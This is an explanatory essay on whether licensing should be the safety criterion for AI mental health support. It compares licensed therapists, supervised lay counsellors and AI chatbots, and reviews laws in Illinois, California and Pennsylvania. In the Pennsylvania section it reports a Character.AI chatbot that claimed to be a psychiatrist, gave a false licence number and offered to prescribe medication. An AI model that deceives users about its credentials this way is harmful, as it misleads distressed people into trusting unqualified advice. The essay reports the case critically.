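# Is professional credentialing the right safety criterion for AI mental health support?

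## Licences, lay counsellors and AI chatbots

AI mental health support is conversation with an AI system about distress or mental illness, whether or not the system was built for that use. Legislators, clinicians and developers disagree about what would make it safe enough to offer. One answer is to require professional credentials, meaning any formal proof of professional standing, such as a degree or a certificate. Several US states now permit therapy through AI only if a licensed professional provides it.

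Since the early 2000s researchers, mostly in poorer countries, have trained people with no mental health credential to treat depression and anxiety from a written manual, under close supervision. In many randomized trials, their patients have improved. If this care didn't depend on the worker having a credential, a chatbot's safety may not depend on one either. The trials don't settle the question, though, because a chatbot differs from a lay health worker, and a treatment can work on average while harming a few of the people who receive it.

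### What a licence certifies

A licence is permission from a state to practise a profession, which a board can withdraw. The *Handbook for Future Licensed Marriage and Family Therapists*, from California's Board of Behavioral Sciences, describes what that state requires of family therapists. Applicants must earn a master's or doctoral degree that includes at least 150 hours of face-to-face counselling. They must also complete 3,000 hours of supervised work over at least 104 weeks (some of the hours can predate the degree) and pass two examinations, one on California law and ethics and one clinical. They need at least six hours of training in assessing suicide risk and intervening. Supervised practice presumably adds to that training, but six hours is a low minimum for the emergency that people most fear a chatbot will miss.

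Clinical social workers follow a similar route. According to the Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Handbook for Future LCSWs*, candidates need a master's degree in social work and the same 3,000 hours, including at least 750 hours of face-to-face psychotherapy. Each week they must spend at least one hour with a supervisor, or two if supervision is in a group. The supervisor must hold a current licence and have practised for two of the past five years. Candidates may practise independently only once they are licensed.

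Every licence has a scope of practice, the range of services its holder may lawfully offer. In California, for example, a licensed educational psychologist may supervise a trainee social worker for no more than 1,200 hours, and only in services related to education.

A licence to practise therapy comes with duties. Licensed therapists must keep what clients tell them confidential unless the law requires disclosure, as it does when a therapist suspects child abuse. Professional associations publish ethics codes on matters such as conflicts of interest and sexual relationships with clients. A client injured by a therapist's negligence can sue for malpractice and can also complain to the licensing board, which investigates complaints and criminal convictions and can discipline the people it licenses.

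A licence provides evidence of a practitioner's past training and a way to hold them accountable for future conduct. A legislature could separate these functions by making a software company answer to a complaints board without treating its product as if it had completed graduate training.

### Non-specialists and lay counsellors

Most of the world has very few specialists, meaning people with a mental health credential, such as psychologists, psychiatrists or clinical social workers. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* (2025) gives a global median of 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people. WHO's *World mental health today* puts low-income countries at just over one per 100,000 and high-income countries at more than 60.

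In low- and middle-income countries, one person in 27 with major depression receives treatment, compared with one in five in high-income countries, according to *A guide to selecting psychological interventions that can be delivered by people without specialist training* (Rangel, Brown and colleagues, 2025). The shortage therefore affects high-income countries too, where four in five people with major depression go untreated.

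Task-sharing arose as a response. It moves part of a specialist's work to non-specialists, people without a mental health credential whom a programme trains to deliver a psychological treatment. Chowdhary, Anand and colleagues (2016), in *The Healthy Activity Program lay counsellor delivered treatment for severe depression*, include "task-specific training and close supervision" in their definition. Rangel and colleagues reviewed ten treatments for adults, lasting 4 to 16 sessions, and found that non-specialists need only 5 to 12 days of training. WHO and UNICEF promote the approach. Sangraula, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of task-sharing scalable mental health interventions on non-specialist providers*, note that programmes in rich countries have also adopted it, especially for groups that ordinary health services have served badly.

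Supervision means that someone more experienced regularly reviews a helper's actual cases and corrects mistakes. Therapists in California must have weekly supervision until they are licensed and may then work alone, whereas lay counsellors must be supervised for as long as they do the work. It is harder to tell how well programmes supervise them. *The experiences of lay health workers trained in task-shifting psychological interventions* (Shahmalak, Blakemore and colleagues, 2019) reviewed ten studies and found that almost none reported the format or content of supervision. Three used mental health professionals as supervisors and two used non-specialists.

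"Non-specialist" is a broad term, and reading it as "layperson" causes much confusion. A nurse with no mental health training is a non-specialist, but she has a clinical credential and years of experience with sick people, and she probably knows what to do when someone collapses. A lay counsellor, in the strict sense, is a non-specialist with no clinical credential. Chowdhary and colleagues use "lay counsellor" more loosely, for anyone without a professional qualification in mental health care, even if they have other qualifications. The strict sense is the useful one for asking what a credential adds.

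The trials mix these groups. In those that Rangel and colleagues tabulate, nurses treated cancer patients in China, Red Cross volunteers helped migrants in Colombia, and mothers in Pakistan and India counselled pregnant women. Three of the trials used psychologists or clinical social workers, because the guide selects treatments designed for non-specialists and then lists the trials of them, whoever delivered the treatment. Counting the whole table as evidence about laypeople would therefore overstate that evidence. The helpers' schooling also varies. In the studies that Shahmalak and colleagues reviewed, one group of helpers in Zimbabwe averaged eight years of education, while two helpers in another study had sixteen.

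### Two treatments that lay counsellors deliver

Behavioural activation is based on the observation that depressed people withdraw from things they used to do, lose the pleasure and sense of accomplishment those things gave them, and feel worse as a result. The counsellor tries to reverse this loop by changing what the person does, without waiting for their mood to lift. *Wearable Digital Sensors to Identify Risks of Postpartum Depression* explains that the full treatment combines activity scheduling with an analysis of how the patient's thinking serves avoidance; versions for non-specialists rely mainly on the scheduling. The best-known lay version is the Healthy Activity Program, which Chowdhary and colleagues developed in India. It takes six to eight sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. According to *Understanding the effects of a complex psychological intervention on symptoms of depression*,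 the first two sessions build the relationship and explain the method, the middle ones set activities and address obstacles to them, and the last ones reinforce progress to prevent relapse. In a third session, for example, the counsellor and a patient might look over her week and notice that her mood was best on the morning she walked to the market. On the other days she stayed in bed to avoid her neighbours' questions, and by the afternoon she felt worse. They would then schedule two short walks for the coming week, each with a day and an hour, and work out what she will do if a neighbour stops her.

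Problem-solving therapy treats distress as partly the result of practical problems that have come to feel unmanageable, and it teaches a routine for managing them. The patient lists the problems, picks one, states it precisely, thinks of several solutions, weighs them, chooses one and plans to try it before the next meeting. The Friendship Bench, a Zimbabwean programme in which lay health workers see patients at primary care clinics, is based on this method. Suppose a man is behind on his rent, has quarrelled with his brother and cannot sleep. He chooses to work on the rent. If he describes the problem only as "money", that is too vague to act on, so the counsellor helps him specify that he owes two months' rent and the landlord wants an answer by Friday. He considers offering instalments, borrowing from a cousin or selling a radio, then decides to see the landlord on Wednesday evening and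 offer instalments. The counsellor asks questions throughout and leaves the solution to him. At the next session they discuss what happened, and if the landlord refused, they return to his other options.

The two methods overlap in practice. The Healthy Activity Program includes some problem-solving, and Problem Management Plus, another widely tested treatment, combines both.

Each method breaks down into steps that a manual can spell out, which makes task-sharing possible and also makes software look like a plausible next deliverer. For the Indian programme, Chowdhary and colleagues began with 22 candidate strategies and asked 15 mental health experts and 43 potential lay counsellors to rate each one, including for the risk of harm if a lay counsellor delivered it. Fifteen strategies passed. Practitioners in later workshops removed religious and spiritual practices because they thought these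 involved moral judgement and might make patients feel guilty. The experts and counsellors were predicting harm, which no one had measured.

A manual for the sessions is not enough, because a patient asked about next week's plans may say that she does not expect to be alive. A protocol therefore also includes rules on whom to treat, what to do about risk and when to refer. In the Indian programme, for example, patients who had not responded by the end of treatment went on to specialist care, according to *Sustained effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of the Healthy Activity Programme*.

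In this research, fidelity is how closely a session follows the treatment manual, and raters usually score it from recordings. High fidelity means that the patient got the treatment the trial tested, but the patient may not have got better.

A noninferiority trial is designed to show that one option is not worse than another by more than a stated margin. Suppose researchers compare lay counsellors with psychologists on a depression scale from 0 to 27, where higher scores are worse, and decide beforehand that a gap of up to 2 points would not matter. The lay counsellors are noninferior if the whole confidence interval for their average final score minus the psychologists' lies below 2. An interval from −1.0 to 1.5 would pass, but one from −1.0 to 3.0 would fail, even though it includes zero and would count as "no significant difference" in an ordinary trial. A small, imprecise trial can easily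 miss a real difference, and the noninferiority design guards against mistaking that failure for equality. Researchers still have to use judgement to set the margin, and a pass on average symptoms is little evidence about rare events such as suicide attempts.

### Three kinds of AI support

Most of the public argument concerns general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Their makers offer them for any purpose, and people use them for help with personal troubles as well as work. Nobody screens users beforehand, and there is usually no treatment plan or defined end.

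The developer of a purpose-built therapy app, by contrast, chooses a treatment, often one with steps like those above, decides whom the app is for and writes rules for what happens when a user mentions suicide. Such an app can have a protocol in the full sense, and researchers can test the app in a trial as they would a lay counsellor.

Tools used by a clinician form another group. They may draft notes, summarise a session, score how closely it followed the intended treatment or suggest a reply, while a professional who knows the patient decides what to do with the output. The groups overlap, since a therapist can use a general chatbot to draft notes and a patient can use the same chatbot at midnight instead of calling the therapist. The three groups differ in who set the tool's purpose and whether a responsible person sees the conversation.

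Use is already common, particularly among young people. One in ten US adults turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The share is 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and older, according to Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026). In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion, as Gault (2026) reported in November in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. "Advice" presumably includes topics unrelated to mental health, so Pew's narrower question is the better guide to mental health use.

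### Four questions inside the word "safe"

People who argue over whether AI support is safe are often answering different questions.

A counsellor or a chatbot might do harm by endorsing a delusion, deepening a patient's guilt or encouraging dependence. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 36% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for depression, while 17% think they do more to help and 33% are unsure. Adults under 30, the heaviest users for emotional support, were the most likely to say "hurt", at 41%. These figures measure beliefs about other people's experience, so they can't show how often chatbots cause harm.

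Help that is harmless in an ordinary week can still fail when someone is in danger. Safety then depends on escalation, which means handing the case to a more qualified person or an emergency service when predefined warning signs appear.

Whether weak help displaces better help depends on what the person would otherwise have had. A mediocre chatbot may be a loss for someone with a good therapist, but a gain for the 26 in 27 who would have had no treatment. The displaced help need not be professional either. In Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field* (2026), young people said they turned to chatbots partly to avoid burdening friends and family. The chatbot may have replaced a conversation with a friend, or they may otherwise have told no one. The Gallup survey has a similar limitation. Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey could not show whether the loneliness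 or the AI use came first.

Can an injured person get redress? A patient harmed by a licensed therapist can complain to the licensing board and sue, but the route is less obvious for someone harmed by a chatbot. A product could do well on the other three questions and still leave that person without redress.

There are three main views on what the safety criterion should be. Supporters of licensing argue that AI should be used in therapy only when a licensed professional delivers the therapy and is accountable for it. Others take task-sharing as their model and argue that an AI service needs the safeguards that made lay counsellors safe: a fixed protocol, tested competence, regular review of real cases and a working system for referring people to more qualified help. A third group would have regulators judge each product by its benefits and harms to users, regardless of who or what provides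 the help.

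## The case for requiring a licensed professional

California state senator Steve Padilla argues that AI "can be a tool in the hands of licensed professionals" but "cannot be the professional itself". He said this in a press release from his office promoting Senate Bill 903 (SB 903), which would have restricted the use of AI in psychotherapy. Illinois already had a law with the same aim, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which is meant to protect people from "unlicensed or unqualified providers, including unregulated artificial intelligence systems".

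Suppose a client tells her therapist that she has been saving up pills. The therapist has had at least some training in assessing suicide risk. She has a legal duty to act as a reasonably careful therapist would, and she may lose her licence if she changes the subject. So she is personally accountable for how she responds. A chatbot that receives the same message has no licence or legal duties of its own, and no board has examined it. Regulators may be able to fine its developer, and the client's family may be able to sue, but probably nobody at the company read the message.

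Accountability seems the strongest part of this argument. A developer could try to match a therapist's training by testing its product thoroughly, but it is much harder to replace someone who is in the conversation, understands what is at stake and is personally accountable for the result.

Professional associations have backed this view. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the California Psychological Association, the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists and the California Behavioral Health Association among the sponsors of SB 903, and recommends that the board support the bill if legislators amend it. The associations know the work well, but their members stand to gain from a law that reserves it for them, so their support is weaker evidence than a disinterested party's would be. Padilla's press release also cites a survey in which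 80% of the American Psychiatric Association's members were at least moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI. This is a problem for any law that relies on those professionals to catch an AI's mistakes.

### Three rules under one name

People who talk about "banning AI therapy" may mean any of three rules. A practice rule allows only licensed people to offer therapy. A review rule lets AI do part of the work if a licensed person checks and approves it. A title rule forbids an AI or its company from claiming a licence it doesn't have.

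An app might ask a depressed man about his week and suggest that he walk to a friend's house on Tuesday. A practice rule would bar the company from offering the app as treatment. A review rule would allow the suggestion once a therapist had approved it. A title rule alone would let the app send the suggestion with no human involved, provided the app isn't presented as a licensed therapist.

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Since "ban" could describe a practice rule or something much narrower, the list doesn't show how many states require a licensed therapist. Pennsylvania, California and Illinois illustrate the three rules, in order from least to most restrictive.

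### Pennsylvania and the chatbot psychiatrist

Troutman Pepper Locke's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania, acting through its State Board of Medicine, sued Character Technologies on 1 May 2026. The company runs Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, including ones made by other users.

According to Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI's developer, a state investigator opened an account and found a character called Emilie, whose profile read "doctor of psychiatry". When he told it that he felt sad, empty and unmotivated, Emilie offered to schedule a mental health assessment, said it could prescribe medication and gave an invalid Pennsylvania licence number (Route Fifty, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals*, 2026). Axios' *Shapiro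 sues AI chatbot over medical advice* (2026) adds that the character claimed a medical degree and seven years of practice.

Pennsylvania could sue Character.AI without a new AI law because its Medical Practice Act already makes it unlawful to "practice, or attempt to offer to practice, medicine and surgery" without a licence. Al Schmidt, who heads the state department that oversees licensing, stated the principle in the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*: "you cannot hold yourself out as a licensed medical professional without proper credentials". The state asked the court to order the company to stop. It did not have to show that anyone had been hurt, and the only user in the exchange with Emilie was an investigator.

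This is the hardest part of the licensing case to dispute. Someone who believes that a psychiatrist is answering may follow advice they would otherwise question, or put off seeing a real psychiatrist. But a rule against false titles corrects only that belief. If Emilie stopped claiming a degree and a licence number, it could still discuss the investigator's low mood in much the same words, and the advice would be no better. Pennsylvania's suit covers slightly more than titles, because offering to assess a patient and prescribe drugs looks like an offer to practise medicine, whatever the character calls itself. A court may have to decide whether a company practises medicine when its software plays a doctor.

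Texas has also opened an investigation into Character.AI chatbots that pose as mental health professionals, according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*. Kentucky instead accused the company under consumer law of exposing minors to harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). Kentucky's claim concerns injury, so it does not depend on whether any chatbot mentioned a licence.

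### California's review rule and its veto

The April 2026 text of SB 903 would have barred anyone from offering psychotherapy, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducted it. By the summer, legislators had replaced that ban with a review rule and a restriction on advertising (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026).

The final text of *SB 903*, reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), would have barred companies from advertising companion chatbots as therapists or as a source of therapy. In psychotherapy services, it would have prohibited AI from making therapeutic decisions, producing diagnoses or treatment plans, detecting emotions or screening patients "without review and approval by a licensed professional". AI would also have needed that review and approval to talk with clients therapeutically, unless the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical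 devices, had approved or cleared it for that use and it complied with federal health privacy law. An earlier, looser draft accepted tools consistent with FDA guidance on low-risk wellness products, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The final bill was written to keep a licensed human in charge, but it still allowed a federal judgement about the product to replace a professional's review of therapeutic conversations.

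The bill also defined "licensed" broadly. Its list of eighteen groups included psychology trainees, social work interns and registered associates who were still accumulating their supervised hours, but not lay counsellors working under the same supervisors. The legislature trusted the trainees because a licensed person supervises them and, presumably, because they are on the way to a licence themselves.

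Accountability became more complicated too. Licensing boards would have enforced the bill and could have sought a court order against an offender. But they would not have disciplined a therapist for faults she couldn't control in an AI tool her employer required. The employer would have been responsible for deploying the tool lawfully. That is fair to the therapist, but it means the licensed person would no longer have been accountable for some of the most worrying failures, such as a badly designed feature that every therapist in a large clinic has to use.

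The Assembly passed the final bill by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. In his veto message, he objected to the breadth of the restrictions, especially the requirement that licensed professionals directly approve routine screening decisions, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). He invited legislators to keep working on ways to preserve professional judgement with fewer requirements. Both final votes exceeded the two-thirds majority needed in each house to override a veto, but GovBuddy notes that overrides are rare.

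The screening clause illustrates his objection. Under SB 903, an AI could have given a new patient a standard depression questionnaire, scored it and sent the score to a licensed professional. It could not have used the score to judge how urgently the patient needed care until such a professional approved. A clinic that screened everyone would have needed approval for each patient, including the many whose answers gave no cause for concern. If requests for approval piled up, urgent cases would be delayed too.

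Newsom's objection was therefore to the cost of review, and he seems to have accepted the principle. He signed another bill, AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for a licensed clinician. It also requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgement when software informs care. (A separate law on minors' use of companion chatbots, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) summarises, relies on independent safety audits and has little to do with licences.)

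### The Illinois act

Illinois has the practice rule that California abandoned. The name and much of the wording of California's SB 903 came from the Illinois act, which took effect on 1 August 2025.

The purpose clause aims to ensure that "qualified, licensed, or certified professionals" deliver therapy and to respect "individual choice and access to community-based and faith-based mental health support". These aims are in tension, and the exemptions show how the legislature reconciled them.

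The scope of Illinois's law depends mostly on its definitions. It defines therapy as any service provided "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". The word "improve" makes this very broad, because many things improve the mental health of people who have no disorder. California's final bill covered only the diagnosis or treatment of a disorder. Illinois's licensed professionals include psychologists, social workers, counsellors, family therapists, psychiatric nurses, music therapists and some certified addiction counsellors. The list omits physicians, including psychiatrists, presumably because legislators assumed that other laws cover them. "Therapeutic communication" includes offering a distressed person "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" in a clinical or professional setting.

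In Illinois, no person or company may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed individual conducts it.

A second set of prohibitions applies to licensed professionals who use AI. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication, or detect emotions or mental states. They may let it draft recommendations and treatment plans, but only if they review and approve them. Review does not make the prohibited uses legal, so a psychologist who let an AI talk to her clients would break the law even if she read every transcript the same evening.

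The ban on detecting mental states could reduce safety. Software that scanned clients' messages between appointments and alerted the therapist to suicidal language would arguably be detecting a mental state, and the act makes no exception for tools that only alert a human. SB 903 would have allowed such a tool with review by a licensed professional.

AI may still help with scheduling, billing, notes, anonymised progress data and lists of referrals, as long as the licensed professional takes full responsibility. A professional who records or transcribes sessions and uses AI to assist must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and why, and get the client's consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

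The Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the act. After a hearing, it can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the degree of harm and the circumstances. The act does not define what counts as one violation. Unless the department counts each conversation separately, the penalty is trivial for a large technology company. The money goes to the department, so an injured client would have to sue under some other law for compensation.

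The act probably doesn't cover the chatbots that most people use. The maker of a general chatbot can argue that it does not provide a service to treat anyone's mental health, even if thousands of users in Illinois confide in it every night. The developer of a purpose-built therapy app can't argue this, because the app offers treatment. So the act probably places the heaviest burden on the products that come closest to having a protocol and are easiest for researchers to test.

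### The same six sessions in Illinois

A six-session course of behavioural activation for depression, like the one lay counsellors deliver in India, follows the same protocol whoever delivers it. A depressed woman in Chicago who is in no immediate danger could in principle receive it in any of the following ways.

| Who or what delivers it | Lawful under the Illinois act? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
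| A licensed psychologist | Yes | A licensed individual conducts the therapy |
| A lay counsellor whom a psychologist supervises every week | No | She treats depression without a licence, and supervision doesn't cure that |
| An AI app on its own | No | The company offers therapy that no licensed individual conducts |
| An AI app whose sessions a psychologist reviews | No | A licensed professional may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients |
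| A peer who has recovered from depression | Only if the peer drops the treatment | Peer support must be "without clinical intervention" |
| A pastor, as explicitly faith-based counselling | Probably | The pastor must act within religious duties and not present it as therapy |
| A printed workbook | Yes | It is public self-help material, if it doesn't purport to offer therapy |

The act holds AI and lay counsellors to the same standard. It would also forbid an Illinois clinic from offering the kind of care that task-sharing programmes have tested in trials, at least if the counsellors had no licence of any sort. The act recognises "any other professional authorized by this State" to provide therapy, which might include some registered trainees but is very unlikely to include someone with only a week or two of training on one manual.

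The lay counsellor could work lawfully if she had been depressed herself and stopped using the activity schedule. She could still meet the same woman every week and offer encouragement, and nobody would have to supervise her. The exemption would cover her only once she had given up the treatment that researchers tested, and it would not require her to keep the treatment's rules about suicide risk. The pastor might be able to use the activity schedule, with prayer added, without any training in it.

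These exemptions make better sense if the legislature mainly wanted to protect what people can assume when someone offers them therapy. A woman who goes to her pastor knows roughly what she is getting, but if she books a therapist, she assumes a licence, with the training and complaints board that go with it. The exemptions are difficult to explain if the reason for the rule is that unlicensed people are too dangerous to talk to someone who is depressed, because people tell pastors and peers about suicidal thoughts too. Religious freedom probably also played a part, since American legislatures are wary of regulating what clergy say to their congregations, whatever they think of the risks.

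But a rule about who may use a professional title would be enough to make labels reliable, and it would still let lay counsellors work under an honest description. Defenders of the Illinois approach therefore need a further reason to forbid the service itself.

### What defenders can say in reply

Supporters of a licensing requirement can argue that exempting pastors and peer supporters doesn't mean a state has found their help safe. A state may tolerate some risk in friendships, congregations and support groups because policing them would be intrusive, and still refuse to let a company build a business on the same risk. A pastor or peer also sees relatively few people, who often know where to find them, and a pastor can visit a parishioner who stops answering the phone. Software can repeat one bad response in a very large number of conversations before anyone notices. Pennsylvania puts Character.AI's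 monthly users at more than 20 million.

Defenders can also doubt that honest labels are enough. A person in despair may treat a sympathetic chatbot as a therapist no matter how often it says it isn't one. On this view, the danger comes from the relationship itself, so the state has to regulate who may offer it.

Supporters' best reply to the example of the lay counsellor is that, in the trials, she followed a protocol and worked under supervision. Without the licence requirement, nothing in Illinois law would oblige a company to provide either. An investigator can look up a licence in a minute, whereas checking that an app has competent supervision would take standards and inspectors. Though crude, the licence requirement may therefore protect more people than a more precise rule that the state can't enforce.

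This is a serious argument, though it depends on whether licensing reduces harm in ordinary practice. It also doesn't justify everything in the Illinois act. The concern about scale applies to software, so it is no reason to forbid a supervised lay counsellor who sees six people a week. And a rule justified by ease of enforcement ought to be replaced once there are standards that inspectors can apply. SB 903's exception for tools with FDA clearance suggests that some supporters of licensing already accept this.

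The harm from waiting depends on where people live. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products*. A practice rule would leave many of them with whatever the exemptions allow, or with a general chatbot that the rule may not cover, rather than with a licensed helper.

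## The case for copying how lay counsellors are supervised

Illinois would forbid a lay counsellor to treat a depressed woman, but in Goa, on India's west coast, lay counsellors do this in a programme whose staff select them, test them and listen to recordings of their sessions. People who take task-sharing as their model think this system is what makes the counsellors safe, and that a similar one could make an AI service safe. A commentary on the physicians' site KevinMD (2026) applies the idea to everyone who offers therapy: "The real danger is unsupervised therapy of any kind." It argues that hardly anyone reviews human therapists' biases, whereas a clinician can read what an AI wrote and correct it.

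The Healthy Activity Program in Goa and Shamiri in Kenya have described their supervision systems in unusual detail. In Shamiri, young adults lead four-week groups for secondary school students, intended to reduce depression and anxiety.

### Choosing and training the counsellors

The Goa programme advertised in newspapers and on local television, and 188 people applied. It rejected anyone with a health qualification, so all its recruits were lay counsellors. *Improving the scalability of psychological treatments in developing countries* (Singla, Weobong and colleagues, 2014) reports that mental health experts chose 128 applicants to interview, and that each interview included a short role play in which the applicant counselled a friend. Thirty-one people completed the training and 19 started an internship. The interns averaged 15 years of education. Twelve of them met the final standard,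 about one in sixteen of the original applicants. Anyone who cites Goa as proof that laypeople can treat depression should mention this selection.

Shamiri has lower entry requirements. Its lay providers must be adults who have finished secondary school in English, and they sit a structured 30-minute interview (Lilan, Mochama and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models*). They then train for two days, including about six hours of practice leading sessions, with feedback from supervisors and peers.

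Training in Goa took three weeks, but it covered a treatment for harmful drinking as well as the one for depression. Other programmes fall in between. *Feasibility of a Low-Intensity Task-Shared Intervention for Common Mental Disorders* reports that counsellors in Goa trained for 40 hours over five days to help survivors of partner violence. *Competency-based training and supervision in group problem management plus* (Aram, Silvela and Ventevogel, 2026) describes seven days of training for helpers in Iraqi Kurdistan to deliver a group version of Problem Management Plus. Courses in East Africa vary more widely, from eight hours to fifteen weeks, according to *Training and supervision of lay mental health workers in community-based interventions* (Kasujja, Asiimwe and colleagues, 2026).

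This training is much shorter than the 3,000 supervised hours California requires. The programmes compensate by keeping the job narrow and continuing to check the work after training ends.

### Testing competence in a role play

A competence test is a scored trial of skills that a helper must pass before seeing clients. Trainees in Goa sat a 150-question multiple-choice exam with a pass mark of 80% and then acted out standard scenarios. Shamiri's trainers score each person on accuracy, timing and general quality, and anyone who falls short practises more and retakes the test before leading a group.

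WHO and UNICEF have tried to standardise such tests. In March 2022 they launched EQUIP (Ensuring Quality in Psychosocial and Mental Health Care), a free website with training materials and rating scales. Its basic scale is ENACT (ENhancing Assessment of Common Therapeutic factors), which covers 15 skills that helpers need for any treatment, including empathy, confidentiality and assessing the risk of self-harm.

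Hemmo, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Piloting competency assessments for an evidence-based brief psychological intervention*, used ENACT in Zurich to assess 13 helpers, nearly all Syrian refugees, who had been delivering Problem Management Plus for about a year and a half. Each helper spent 15 minutes with an actor playing a new client while a psychologist scored the conversation. The actor raised set topics, with lines such as "There are moments when I think about killing myself", and could prompt the helper up to three times on each. The full assessment, which included further role plays on the treatment itself and feedback, took 65 minutes per person.

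The rater ticks off the behaviours seen and then gives each skill one of four levels, which *Perspectives on competency-based feedback for training non-specialists to deliver psychological interventions* defines. This is how they apply to the item on exploring a client's feelings:

| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any unhelpful or harmful behaviour | Forces the client to describe emotions |
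| 2 | No harmful behaviour, but not all the basic skills | Leaves out at least one basic skill on the list |
| 3 | No harmful behaviour and all the basic skills | Encourages the client to share feelings, in an appropriate way, and shows the other basic skills |
| 4 | Everything in level 3, plus an advanced skill | Also asks the client to reflect on what sharing emotions was like |

A single harmful behaviour puts the helper at level 1 for that skill, however good the rest of the conversation was. If the rater added up points instead, kindness could make up for a dangerous remark.

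In Zurich, the harmful behaviours included criticising the client's concerns, interrupting, and lecturing the client against self-harm on religious grounds. A well-meaning friend might do any of these. On this scale, "harmful" means that experts consider the behaviour potentially harmful. The behaviours were observed in role play with an actor, so nobody was hurt.

By that standard, most health workers do badly before training. In *A mixed methods evaluation of a World Health Organization competency-based training package*, Pedersen, Shrestha and colleagues (2023) tested 150 nurses, obstetricians, community health workers and students in Nepal, Peru and Uganda before a course of about 20 hours. All but two did something harmful on at least one test item. In Peru, results did not differ significantly between practising health workers and psychology students, although the sample of 81 may have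 been too small to detect a difference. This gives some support to the view that a clinical credential does not guarantee these skills.

ENACT has limits as a test of who should be allowed to practise. EQUIP's developers could use it to certify workers, but Hemmo and colleagues point out that someone would first have to set benchmarks and decide what happens to those who fail. They also want more research on whether high scores lead to better results for clients. Programmes can also choose which items to use, and the trial in *Using technology to scale-up training and supervision of community health workers* dropped confidentiality and risk management as "more clinical". A health worker could therefore be rated satisfactory without a rater seeing how she would respond to a suicidal mother.

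### Practice cases, the manual and screening

Trainees who pass the tests usually start with a few closely supervised cases. The Goa interns treated patients for four months under expert supervision. In *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of a community intervention in enhancing access to care*, a later Indian trial of the same treatment, new counsellors each completed two supervised cases. The Zurich helpers also had two practice clients.

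From then on, the counsellor officially works from the manual. *Delivering low-intensity psychological interventions in low- and middle-income countries* (Kurniawan, Nova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 studies of lay workers' experiences and found that the workers often went well beyond the manual. They helped clients find food or money and stepped into family conflicts. One worker visited a husband who was beating his wife and counselled him too. An app that followed the manual perfectly might therefore lack some of what protected clients.

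Someone other than the counsellor decides who enters treatment. Patel, Weobong and colleagues (2014), in *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of lay counsellor-delivered psychological treatments*, set out the rules for the Goa trials. Health assistants gave clinic patients a nine-item depression questionnaire, with a cut-off of 14 out of 27 for moderate to severe depression. They excluded patients who were pregnant, needed urgent medical care, were intoxicated or could not communicate clearly in any of the programme's four languages. The plan also capped recruitment at the first two or three eligible patients a day, partly to limit counsellors' caseloads.

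### Weekly supervision and recorded sessions

In Goa, counsellors met for supervision every week in small groups, for up to 90 minutes. During the internship, a group was typically an expert, the counsellor whose session was being reviewed and three or four of her peers. They listened to a recording of the whole session, which lasted 43 minutes on average. Each person scored it independently before the discussion, so that nobody would simply agree with the expert. The scale for depression treatment had 15 items on the treatment and 10 on general counselling skills, each rated from 0 ("not done") to 4 ("excellent").

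Ninety minutes of supervision a week is up to 75 hours in a working year, more than many of these counsellors spend in training. But most of that time goes to other counsellors' cases. Based on figures from Singla and colleagues, each counsellor had roughly one of her own sessions scored per month. In the Indian arm of *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of the peer-delivered Thinking Healthy Programme*, the plan was for experts to score 5% of recordings. The trial in Pakistan did not record sessions because women found recording unacceptable.

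Shamiri's lay providers meet a supervisor for an hour a week, alone or in a small group, and each supervisor has about ten providers. The supervisors sometimes ask for a recording but don't have time to listen to whole sessions systematically. They rely mainly on notes and on what the provider tells them, and a provider who doesn't realise she has made a mistake is unlikely to report it.

Lilan and colleagues tested whether AI could fill this gap. Their tool transcribed recordings of 52 group sessions, held in a mixture of English, Kiswahili and Sheng, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, to score them from 1 to 7 on six aspects of fidelity. The AI gave an average score of 5.14, while the human raters gave 5.93. Agreement between the two ranged from −0.06 to 0.20 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect, so the AI's scores gave almost no indication of which sessions the humans thought better.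 A second measure, which gives credit for near misses, showed substantial agreement on three of the six aspects. On that measure, the human raters agreed with one another only moderately, at 0.42 to 0.60. A newer model might do better, but the human ratings it would have to match are not very consistent.

### When a client mentions suicide

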